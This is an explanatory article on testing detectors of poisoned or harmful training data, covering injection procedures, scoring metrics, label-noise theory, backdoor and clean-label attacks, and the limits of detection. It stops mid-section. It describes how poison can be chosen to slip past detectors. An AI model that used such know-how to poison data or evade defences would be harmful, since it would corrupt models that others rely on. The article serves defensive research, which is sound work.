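# Injecting mislabelled and harmful examples to test detectors of unsafe training data, and what such tests show about real poisoning

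## How an injection test of a detector works

A large set of examples used to train a machine-learning model may include some that are wrong or harmful. A photograph of a wolf may be labelled "dog", or a chatbot's training conversations may include an answer that helps someone commit a crime. Such examples can get in by accident, but someone may also add them on purpose to make the trained model misbehave, which researchers call data poisoning. A detector is any method that scores training examples by how likely they are to be unsafe or wrong, so that developers can inspect or delete those with the highest scores.

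In an injection test, researchers measure how well a detector works by adding corrupted or harmful examples to a data set they assume is benign, recording which ones they added, and checking how many the detector finds. The injection rate is the share of the whole training set that they injected. These tests give exact scores, but only for planted examples. Developers need to know when a good score on planted examples predicts a good score on poison that nobody recorded.

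### Why researchers plant the bad examples themselves

We can say that a detector found 80% of the bad examples in a data set only if we know how many bad examples there were. That requires knowing whether each example is bad, which researchers call the ground truth. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that real-world corpora don't include this information.

People can rarely list every bad example in a training set by hand. Tulu 3, a public data set for tuning language models, holds 939,343 examples in the version that Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) filtered in *Follow the Gradient*. Reading a random sample doesn't help much, because bad examples are usually rare. If one in a thousand is harmful, a person who reads a thousand will find about one. Even a careful reader can miss some, such as the examples that *Follow the Gradient* addresses, which weaken a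 model's safety but contain nothing that looks harmful.

It takes less work to run the detector on real data and read only the examples it ranks highest. This shows how many of those examples are bad, but not how many bad ones the detector missed. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making data attribution more efficient, gives an example. Its gradient-based scores identified a harmful example in the tuning data of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. The response in that example raises safety concerns but then contains the discriminatory monologue the user asked for. A text-similarity search had not retrieved it. Although this was a real find, it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

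The same case raises a problem for injection tests, which need a benign data set to start from. If public tuning data contain unlisted harmful examples, testers who start from such data are only assuming that the data are benign.

### The procedure

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution methods by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), includes a typical injection test. It goes like this:

1. Take a data set assumed to be benign. Jiao and colleagues use 10,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues.
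2. Corrupt some of the examples or add harmful ones, and record which they are. In one version Jiao and colleagues add 97 unsafe examples from a collection named ToxicChat, an injection rate of just under 1%.
3. Train a model on the mixture. For language models this usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set.
4. Give every training example a score with the detector and sort the examples by score.
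5. Compare the ranking with the record.
6. Remove the top-ranked examples. Jiao and colleagues remove 30.
7. Train the model again on what is left, and see whether it still misbehaves.

Before scoring a detector, researchers also need to check that the injected examples changed the model. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B showed the harmful behaviour on 0.53% of test items after fine-tuning on clean data and on 100% after fine-tuning on the mixture. The effect was much smaller in *DATE-LM*, where the unsafe ToxicChat examples raised the rate of unsafe answers by Llama-3.2-1B from 11.3% to 17.3%. The first setting is presumably easier for a detector that looks for the examples that changed the model.

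Not every test includes all seven steps. A detector that only reads text needs no trained model. Some researchers stop after comparing the ranking with the record, because retraining takes a lot of compute.

### Changing a label and adding an example

The label of a training example is the answer that the example teaches. What this is depends on the kind of training.

In classification, the label is a class, and changing the label of a bicycle photograph from "bicycle" to "tractor" corrupts it. In instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, the label is the whole response. If the request is "How many minutes are there in two hours?", replacing the response "120" with "90" corrupts the label. In preference data, each example has one request and two responses, and the label marks which response is better. If the request is for a thank-you note to a neighbour, and the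 responses are a friendly note and a soup recipe, marking the recipe as better corrupts the label without changing any of the text.

In all of these cases the input is unchanged and the data set keeps its size. The researcher also still has the correct labels, so they can correct each bad example instead of deleting it. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a similar correction on real preference data, where nobody had a record of the correct labels. Deleting the response pairs that a detector flagged cut a harmful behaviour of OLMo 2 7B by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the same pairs cut it by 78%.

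Adding a harmful example, unlike mislabelling an existing one, brings in a new input as well as a new answer. The added examples usually come from another collection, with its own topics, typical length and tone, so a detector may find them by recognising the collection instead of the harm. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues take the benign conversations from UltraChat and the unsafe ones from elsewhere, so they also run a second version of the test with safety-aligned distractors, which are harmful requests answered with a refusal. These look like the unsafe examples, but a detector should not flag them.

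Corrupting labels can also remove a shortcut. In another *DATE-LM* task, attribution methods must find the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. In older such tests, a simple search for shared words did very well because the training example and the model's answer used the same words. Jiao and colleagues consistently changed half of the training examples about each chosen entity, so that the model learned, for instance, that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. The word search then did worse than most of the attribution methods.

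### Three families of detector

Content classifiers read an example and judge whether the text is harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known ones, both language models fine-tuned for moderation. When Jiao and colleagues use such a classifier as a detector, they score each example by the probability the classifier assigns to the verdict "unsafe". The score doesn't depend on which model is later trained on the data. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, object that classifiers are expensive to train and cover only the categories of harm their developers chose in advance. Reddy and colleagues argue that classifiers are also weak against data that do damage without looking harmful.

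Outlier and similarity methods compare examples with one another. An outlier method flags examples that lie far from the rest by some measure, on the assumption that bad examples are unusual. It needs no known unsafe examples to start from. A similarity method compares the training data with a small reference set of known unsafe examples. One common version, Rep-Sim, uses a language model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each text. It measures how closely the hidden state for a training example matches those for the reference examples. The filter in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) also works on internal representations.

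*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. The direct method is to delete one example, retrain the model, and repeat for every example, which takes 10,000 training runs for a set of 10,000 examples. Even the usual approximation takes hundreds of runs, according to Jiao and colleagues, so most attribution methods for language models use gradients instead of retraining.

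Researchers disagree about whether similarity methods count as attribution. Jiao and colleagues treat Rep-Sim as a non-attribution baseline because it doesn't estimate an example's effect on the model. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a later version of the work by Pan and colleagues, counts similarity between hidden states as attribution.

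### The gradient-similarity score

A model's loss on a training example is a number that is high when the model gives the example's label a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each adjustable number (parameter) in the model, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, so the gradient describes how training on the example would change the model.

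Write $z$ for a training example, $z'$ for an example in the reference set $R$, $\theta$ for the parameters and $\ell$ for the loss. The gradient-similarity score of $z$ is

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{z' \in R} \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and the score is its average over the reference set. The score measures how closely the direction of a training step on $z$ matches that of a training step on the known unsafe examples. A value near 1 means the directions are almost the same, and a value near 0 means they are nearly unrelated. A negative value means training on $z$ pushes the model away from the unsafe answers.

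The reason this says something about cause is a short calculation. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on $z$, the loss on $z'$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)$$

If the product of the two gradients is positive, the loss on the unsafe reference example goes down, and the model becomes more likely to give that unsafe answer. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi et al., 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up these products over copies of the model saved at different points in training. Because TracIn doesn't divide by the lengths of the gradients, a few outlying examples with very large gradients get too much credit, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes. Cosine similarity divides by these lengths, and in the *DATE-LM* tests, methods that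 use it beat those that use the plain product on average.

This calculation is still an approximation. It covers one small step on one example, whereas real training takes many steps on batches of examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the one-example-at-a-time assumption unrealistic. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

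The results also depend heavily on the reference set. Jiao and colleagues fill theirs with held-out examples from the same collection as the injected ones. When they instead used unsafe answers that the trained model had produced, the gradient-similarity ranking for one collection of unsafe examples, with the small model Pythia-1B, fell from perfect to no better than chance. Someone auditing a real data set for unknown poison has no held-out sample of it and may have only the model's bad answers to work from. The standard test is therefore easier than a real audit, at least for detectors that need a reference set.

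### Scoring the ranking

Suppose a data set has ten examples, two of them injected, and a detector ranks the injected ones first and fourth. The tester chooses a cut-off and treats everything above it as flagged.

Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged examples that are injected. Recall, $R$, is the share of injected examples that the detector flagged. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both $P$ and $R$ are high.

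| Examples flagged | Injected among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

All of these numbers depend on the cut-off, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't require choosing one. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the list. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each rank where an injected example appears. Here that gives (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

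A random ranking gets an AUPRC of about the injection rate. In a list of only ten examples it scores higher, 0.37 on average, but the difference fades in longer lists. With 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign ones, a random ranking gets about 0.01, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is far above chance there but no better than chance in a data set that is half poison. Precision also falls as injected examples get rarer, even if the detector is no worse at telling them apart from benign ones.

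Published figures also need careful reading. Li and colleagues report AUPRC and precision among the top 10, 50, 100 and 250 examples. They compute AUPRC on only the top part of the ranking, so it isn't the same quantity as an AUPRC over the full list. Precision at a fixed cut-off can also have a ceiling below 1. If there are 66 injected examples, as in one version of the *DATE-LM* test, precision among the top 100 can't exceed 0.66.

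Reddy and colleagues use another measure, the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. In the list of ten, 14 of the 16 possible pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.88. A random ranking scores about 0.5 whatever the injection rate, so the ROC-AUC can be high even when most of the flagged examples are benign.

All these measures are accurate only if the record is complete. Suppose the second-ranked example was already harmful before the test, but nobody knew. The detector correctly flagged it, but the tester counts it as a false alarm, so precision at two is recorded as 0.50 instead of 1.00.

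### Removing, retraining and measuring again

The last steps test whether finding the examples helps make the trained model safer. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of unsafe test prompts to which the trained model gives an unsafe answer. Jiao and colleagues have GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 and count only the 5s as unsafe.

A fall in this rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, because deleting any data can change a model. *TraceGuard* (2026), which tests a filter for poisoned image-and-text data, includes two controls. One removes the same number of examples at random. The other, an "oracle", removes every poisoned example and keeps every clean one, which shows the best result a detector could achieve.

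Higher recall may barely lower the attack success rate. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports both measures for several detectors. Random removal caught 10.5% of the poison and left an attack success rate of 80.9%. One version of gradient similarity caught 22.3%, but the attack success rate was still 79.5%, probably because the remaining poison was enough to teach the behaviour. The cut-off in *DATE-LM* raises a similar problem. Only 30 examples are removed, so even a perfect detector would leave 67 of the 97 unsafe ones in place.

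Rosser and Lee ran a test with both controls in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations. Training on this mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.72% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples with each method and retrained the model each time.

| Removal method | Injected examples found | Harmful answers after retraining |
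|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC (gradient-based attribution) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation-based attribution | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe (a simple classifier on the model's internal activations) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.00% |

The activation-based method found slightly fewer of the injected examples than EK-FAC but was about twice as effective at reducing the behaviour, so it matters which examples a detector finds as well as how many. But every method beat random removal, and two of them eliminated or nearly eliminated the behaviour, so a developer might well have trusted them on this evidence.

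Rosser and Lee then applied the same kinds of detector to ordinary tuning data for OLMo-3 7B, to remove habits that nobody had injected, such as using bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, deleting the top-ranked 10% of examples worked no better than deleting 10% at random. The main exception was the habit of refusing harmful requests. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had many of these habits before tuning, and that almost any chat data would bring them out. If so, no small group of examples was responsible, and the poor results don't show a flaw in the detectors. Real poisoning is different because someone did add specific examples. But an injection test guarantees that such a group exists and usually provides the detector with a good description of it, while a developer with a misbehaving model and a million unread examples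 has neither that guarantee nor that description.

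## What theory says about random corruption and deliberate poisoning

Researchers who corrupt labels for a test usually pick the examples at random, while a poisoner picks them to do damage. The theory of learning from bad data explains how much this difference matters, and simple arithmetic shows how a detector's precision depends on the injection rate.

### Three models of label noise

Label noise means wrong labels in training data, whatever caused them. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world data sets are corrupted. Researchers often describe the noise with a transition matrix $T$, a table with one row and one column for each class. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example whose true class is $i$ has the recorded label $j$. The diagonal entries are therefore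 the probabilities of a correct label, and each row adds up to 1.

Here are two such matrices for the classes dog, cat and fish, in that order. In both, 20% of the labels in each class are wrong.

$$T_{\text{uniform}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.10 & 0.10 \\ 0.10 & 0.80 & 0.10 \\ 0.10 & 0.10 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{class}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.18 & 0.80 & 0.02 \\ 0.10 & 0.10 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}$$

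The first matrix shows uniform noise, also called symmetric noise. With $c$ classes and a noise rate of $\tau$, each diagonal entry is $1-\tau$ and every other entry is $\tau/(c-1)$, so all wrong labels are equally likely.

The second matrix shows class-dependent noise, in which some mistakes are more likely than others. Here, a mislabelled dog is usually labelled "cat" and rarely "fish". Testers can choose the numbers in several ways. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes one version in which a mislabelled example always gets the next class in the list. This is easy to program but can be unrealistic, since an alphabetical list might lead to automobiles being labelled as birds. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes a more realistic method, in which testers train a classifier, count how often it confuses each pair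 of classes, and use those frequencies as $T$.

Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label also depends on the input $x$, so we write it as $p(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i, x)$, where $y$ is the true class and $\tilde{y}$ the recorded one. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. A single matrix can't represent this, because it gives every dog photograph the same chance of being mislabelled. Song and colleagues consider instance-dependent noise more realistic but say it has been studied less because it is complex. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) presents a way to simulate it by using a model's predictions and uncertainty to give each image its own flip rate.

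A tester produces uniform noise by picking examples at random and giving each a random other class. If the tester instead draws the new label from all the classes, including the correct one, some labels stay correct. With ten classes, a planned noise rate of 20% is then 18%. Preference data have only two possible labels, so randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses is uniform noise with $c=2$ classes. A written response to an instruction doesn't come from a fixed list, so no matrix of label-flip probabilities can describe all the ways to corrupt it.

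Random label flips are probably easier to detect than human labelling mistakes. They mostly affect clear examples, such as a sharp photograph of a dog relabelled "fish", where the new label conflicts strongly with the rest of the training data. People tend to mislabel unclear examples, where even the correct label looks doubtful.

### Why random flips often do little damage

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random flips don't change which classifier looks best on average. Suppose there are two classes, and each label flips with probability $\eta$, which is below 1/2. Let $R$ be a classifier's true error rate. The classifier disagrees with the recorded label if it is wrong and the label didn't flip, or if it is right and the label did flip. The disagreement rate is therefore

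$$R(1-\eta) + (1-R)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

Expected disagreement with the noisy labels rises with the true error $R$, so the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest expected disagreement. For example, if 20% of labels flip at random, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the recorded labels on average, and one with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to three, so a learner needs more data to tell which is better.

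In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite the general result that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy despite randomly flipped labels, as long as the noise rate is not too close to 1/2. This is less reassuring for large neural networks because, as Song and colleagues point out, they can memorise wrong labels and then become less accurate on new data.

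The limits are much stricter when an adversary chooses the corruption. Blanc and colleagues compare two standard models. Under malicious noise, the adversary controls each example with probability $\eta$ and can replace both its input and its label with anything. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole data set before picking which examples to replace. Under mild conditions, the lowest error that a fixed classification rule can guarantee is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ for malicious noise and $2\eta$ for nasty noise. If $\eta$ is 5%, these limits are about 5.3% and 10%, and more data from the same source doesn't lower them. With random label flips at the same rate, more data can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, provided a perfect classifier exists.

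The extra danger of deliberate poisoning comes from the adversary's ability to choose which examples to corrupt or to change inputs as well as labels, rather than from hostile intent alone. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can change only labels, and only on examples selected at random. Learning by picking the classifier that best fits the data then needs no more data than it does under random label flips. An intuitive reason is that each input keeps its correct label most of the time.

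Injection tests often put deliberately harmful content in randomly chosen places, which is closer to malicious noise than to nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues prove that the two are essentially equivalent for efficient algorithms that must work on any distribution of inputs. But if the distribution is fixed, the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate may differ by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses specially constructed learning problems and a cryptographic assumption, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for ordinary photographs or text, only that we can't assume it is small.

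### The poisoner's optimisation problem

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, say that data poisoning can be written as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem inside another. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of altered data sets that the attacker is able to produce, and let $A(\theta)$ measure how well a model with parameters $\theta$ serves the attacker's goal. In general form, the problem is

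$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{C}} A(\theta^*(D')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(D') \in \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D')$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, in which the developer finds the parameters that minimise the training loss $L$ on the altered data $D'$. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the altered data that will produce the model that best serves the attacker's goal after the developer has trained on them. This goal may be untargeted, such as making the model less accurate in general, or targeted at particular inputs.

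A random test replaces the attacker's choice with a draw from some distribution $Q$ over the same set $\mathcal{C}$. Averaging over many draws gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{D' \sim Q}\big[A(\theta^*(D'))\big] \;\le\; \max_{D' \in \mathcal{C}} A(\theta^*(D'))$$

A detector's recall on the corruption that is hardest to find can't exceed its average recall over random corruptions, but it can be far lower. Repeating the random test gives a more precise estimate of the average but doesn't show how low recall can be in the worst case.

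Suppose a spam filter's training set has 10,000 emails, 50 of which are genuine messages from one bank. A tester who flips 50 labels at random will mislabel an average of 0.25 messages from the bank. A poisoner who also flips 50 labels could choose all 50 of the bank's messages, and the filter might then learn to block the bank's messages while working normally on everything else. The chance that a random test would pick exactly those 50 emails is about 1 in $10^{135}$.

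A detector that compares each label with the labels of similar examples would also perform differently in the two cases. When labels are flipped at random, a mislabelled bank email stands out because the similar emails around it are labelled correctly. The targeted change gives all the bank's emails the same wrong label, so none stands out. The detector could therefore find nearly every random flip and miss all of the targeted ones.

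Real poisoners may not achieve the worst case. The bilevel problem takes a lot of computation to solve, and Goldblum and colleagues describe many known attacks as heuristic approaches to it. An attacker may also not know what other data the developer will use or how the developer will train the model. Real poison could therefore be easier to detect than the worst case, but we can't learn how much easier from a test with random corruption.

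### What an attacker can change

The set $\mathcal{C}$ depends on the attacker's access to the data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into those that change only labels, only inputs, or both.

An attacker may control only the labels, as a crowdsourcing worker does when classifying photographs that the developer supplies. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) show in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that this can be enough to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, even if no training image contains that trigger. They changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and none of the images. The trained model then gave the attacker's chosen answer on 99.4% of test images with the trigger, while its accuracy on normal images fell by only 1.8%.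 The theory above gives no reason to expect that flipping a random 2% of labels would have a similar effect. Two data sets can therefore have the same injection rate and the same kind of alteration but affect the model very differently.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the inputs, so every label remains correct. A person who checks the labels against the images will find no mistakes, and neither will a detector built to find labelling errors. Randomly flipping labels or adding openly harmful examples does not test a detector against this kind of attack.

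An attacker who controls both the input and the label can add entirely invented examples. According to Zhao and colleagues, most backdoor attacks are of this kind. Anyone who contributes complete conversations to a language model's tuning set has this control, because they write both the request and the response. Someone paid only to choose the better of two responses controls just the label.

### Can a detector tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

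Many detectors treat poisoned examples as outliers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this can't work in general. Without assumptions about what normal data look like or how the attack works, they claim, nothing distinguishes a backdoor trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

They argue from examples instead of giving a formal proof. In one, they added hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct label "cat". A model trained on these data tended to classify other things as cats if they had a hat. But photographs of cats in hats are plausible, and a collection could contain many of them by accident. In another example, models trained on unaltered ImageNet associated tennis balls so strongly with one class that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated image could change the prediction.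 The tennis ball works like a trigger, even though nobody poisoned the data.

If a detector flags the hats but not the tennis balls, it must be using some assumption about which patterns are suspicious. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind four existing types of defence:

| Type of defence | What it assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for outliers in the model's internal representations | Poisoned and clean examples are separate there | An attacker who knows the defence makes them overlap |
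| Looks for a trigger of a certain size or shape | The trigger has that form | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Looks for examples that don't help the model on clean data | Poisoned examples don't improve clean accuracy | The poisoned examples have correct labels and do help |
| Trains the model so that a few changed examples can't alter its answers | Common features are enough for good accuracy | The task also depends on rare features |

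The third assumption failed in some of their experiments. They trained models on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, removed suspicious examples with several methods, and retrained. With a defence based on the third assumption, accuracy on images containing the trigger returned to more than 85% in six of the eight set-ups, but reached only 82.3% and 71.3% in the other two. The poisoned examples had correct labels in those two set-ups, but also in two of the six where the defence succeeded.

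The argument also applies to detectors for language-model data. Content classifiers rely on the harm being visible in the text. Similarity methods such as Rep-Sim rely on the poison resembling the known unsafe examples in the reference set. Gradient similarity can match texts that look different, but only if training on the poison moves the model in the same direction as training on the reference examples. The standard injection test takes its reference and injected examples from one collection, so the last two conditions hold by design.

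The claim is less of a problem for openly harmful data. If a response explains how to commit a crime, a developer can object to the text without knowing who wrote it or why, so the assumption about what counts as harmful is easy to state and defend. The claim is a bigger problem when every example looks acceptable and only the combined effect is harmful.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that a detector that knows nothing about the attacker's method can't reliably decide whether a data set contains a backdoor for every possible attack, unless the number of different possible examples is very small. This holds even if the detector has the full training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. An error rate of 10% would require a training set of at least $10^{3697}$ examples for images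 in the CIFAR-10 format, compared with a minimum of about 10 for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements.

These numbers cover every mathematically possible combination of clean data and attack, including ones that would never occur. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still succeed in specific situations, and conclude that detectors need explicit assumptions about the data or the attacker. So a good score in an injection test is evidence, but only about poison that fits the detector's assumptions.

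Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They call a feature strong if adding one more training example that contains it changes the model's predictions a lot. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 models for each set-up, usually on random halves of the training set. In seven of the eight set-ups, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with a ROC-AUC of at least 97%. In the eighth, where 5% of the data was poisoned, it was only 60.9%.

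The method failed because the training set contained too much poison. Even half of the set had enough poisoned examples to teach the backdoor fully, so adding more made no difference and the estimated strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% samples instead, the ROC-AUC rose to 99.3%. They could diagnose the failure because they knew which examples were poisoned. A developer with real data wouldn't know that the sample size needed changing.

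### How precision depends on the injection rate

Poison can also be much rarer in real data than in a test. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, in some settings, the number of poisoned examples sufficient for a successful backdoor doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. For example, the same few hundred examples could be enough whether they make up 1% of a small data set or a tiny fraction of a large one. This gives developers a reason to worry about very low rates of poisoning, although Manoj and Blum also describe learning problems in which backdoors can't succeed.

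Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the benign examples. In a data set of 100,000 examples, the results would be:

| Injection rate | Injected examples | Correctly flagged | Benign but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
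| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 1% |

Precision falls because there are fewer injected examples to find, while the number of false alarms stays at around 1,000. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the injection rate, the formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

To reach 50% precision at an injection rate of 0.01%, this detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, about 110 times lower than its current one.

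Most injection tests are too small to show whether a detector is that good. In a test with 10,000 benign examples, a false positive rate of 0.009% would mean about one false alarm. Even if there were none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. With 90% recall and an injection rate of 0.01%, precision would then be only 23%. Some researchers don't measure false alarms on clean cases. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all backdoor defences are evaluated only on models that contain a backdoor.

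A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the last row of the table, a person who reads about 1,009 flagged examples, rather than all 100,000, will find nine of the ten bad ones. Deleting everything flagged would remove only 1% of the data. In one of their set-ups, Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the top-ranked 10% of examples when only 1.5% were poisoned, so at least 85% of the deleted examples must have been clean. After retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. But low precision is a serious problem if a flag leads to an accusation against a contributor, or if the benign examples that look suspicious are valuable, such as refusals of harmful requests.

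A developer who wants to apply a test result to a different injection rate should therefore take the recall and the false positive rate at a fixed score threshold and use the formula to calculate the new precision. F1 and AUPRC depend on precision, so they also change with the injection rate. ROC-AUC stays the same if the score distributions of injected and benign examples don't change.

Even recall and the false positive rate carry over to new data only if the benign examples are similar to the old ones, the poison is of the same kind, and the detector's scores don't depend on the injection rate. A content classifier that reads one example at a time meets the last condition. Outlier methods may not meet it, because bad examples look less unusual when there are more of them. Methods that use the trained model may not either, because the amount of poison affects what the model learns. For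 these two kinds of detector, the tester needs to repeat the whole test, including the training, at the injection rates the developer expects.

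## Experiments with flipped labels, and comparisons with human labelling errors

In theory, random label flips should be easier to find than human mistakes. Researchers have tested attribution methods with flips since at least 2017, and several groups later compared flips with more realistic mistakes. Some measured how well a method finds the wrong labels, while others measured how much accuracy a model loses when trained on them. Realistic mistakes do seem harder to find, but they harm the model more than flips in some data sets and less in others.

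### Flipped labels in a spam filter

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 training emails in Enron1, a public collection of spam and genuine emails. They trained a simple classifier on the words in each email, then simulated a person who checks the emails one by one and corrects any flipped label. The order of checking matters because a real person wouldn't have time to check every email.

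One order put the emails with the highest training loss first, and another was random. The third used self-influence, the estimated effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. With self-influence, the simulated person found the flipped labels sooner than with either other order, and the classifier's accuracy on new emails recovered sooner too. Koh and Liang repeated the test 40 times with different emails flipped, and the share of flips found hardly varied.

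Self-influence compares each example only with itself, so a developer can compute it without a reference set, even for a real data set whose errors nobody has listed. Koh and Liang mention that such errors can come from crowdworkers who label carelessly or adversaries who corrupt labels on purpose. Their random flips don't closely imitate either source, because every email had the same chance of getting a wrong label.

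### Why a wrong label raises self-influence

TracIn, the attribution method that adds up products of gradients over saved copies of the model, gives a simple version of self-influence. When both gradients belong to the same example $z$, the sum becomes

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \,\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters in the $i$-th saved copy and $\eta_i$ for the step size. Each term contains the squared length of the gradient, so self-influence is high for an example that produced large gradients during training. Cosine similarity would be useless here because it is always 1 between a gradient and itself.

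In a spam classifier like Koh and Liang's, the gradient for one email is $(p-y)x$, where $x$ describes the words, $p$ is the model's probability that the email is spam, and $y$ is 1 if the email is labelled spam and 0 if it is labelled genuine. Suppose the model gives a genuine email a 5% probability of being spam. If its label is right, $p-y$ is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. If someone has flipped the label, $p-y$ is −0.95 and its square is 0.9025, which is 361 times as large.

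Koh and Liang's own version estimates how much the loss on $z$ would rise if we deleted $z$ and trained the model again. For $n$ training examples, the increase is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives the most weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, where the other examples hardly constrain the model. An email full of rare words can therefore have high self-influence even if its label is correct.

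An example's neighbours also affect how much deleting it changes the model. If ten nearly identical emails all have the same wrong label, deleting one changes little, because the model still learns the mistake from the other nine. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, the paper that introduced TracIn, makes this objection to influence functions in general. Deletion-based self-influence should therefore work best on isolated mistakes, and random flips are mostly isolated.

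### Wrong labels that look plausible

The TracIn paper reused Koh and Liang's test but made the wrong labels more plausible. Pruthi and colleagues first trained a model on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. To imitate real mistakes, they then relabelled 10% of the training images, giving each one the incorrect class to which this model assigned the highest probability. A truck, for example, would probably be labelled an automobile rather than a frog.

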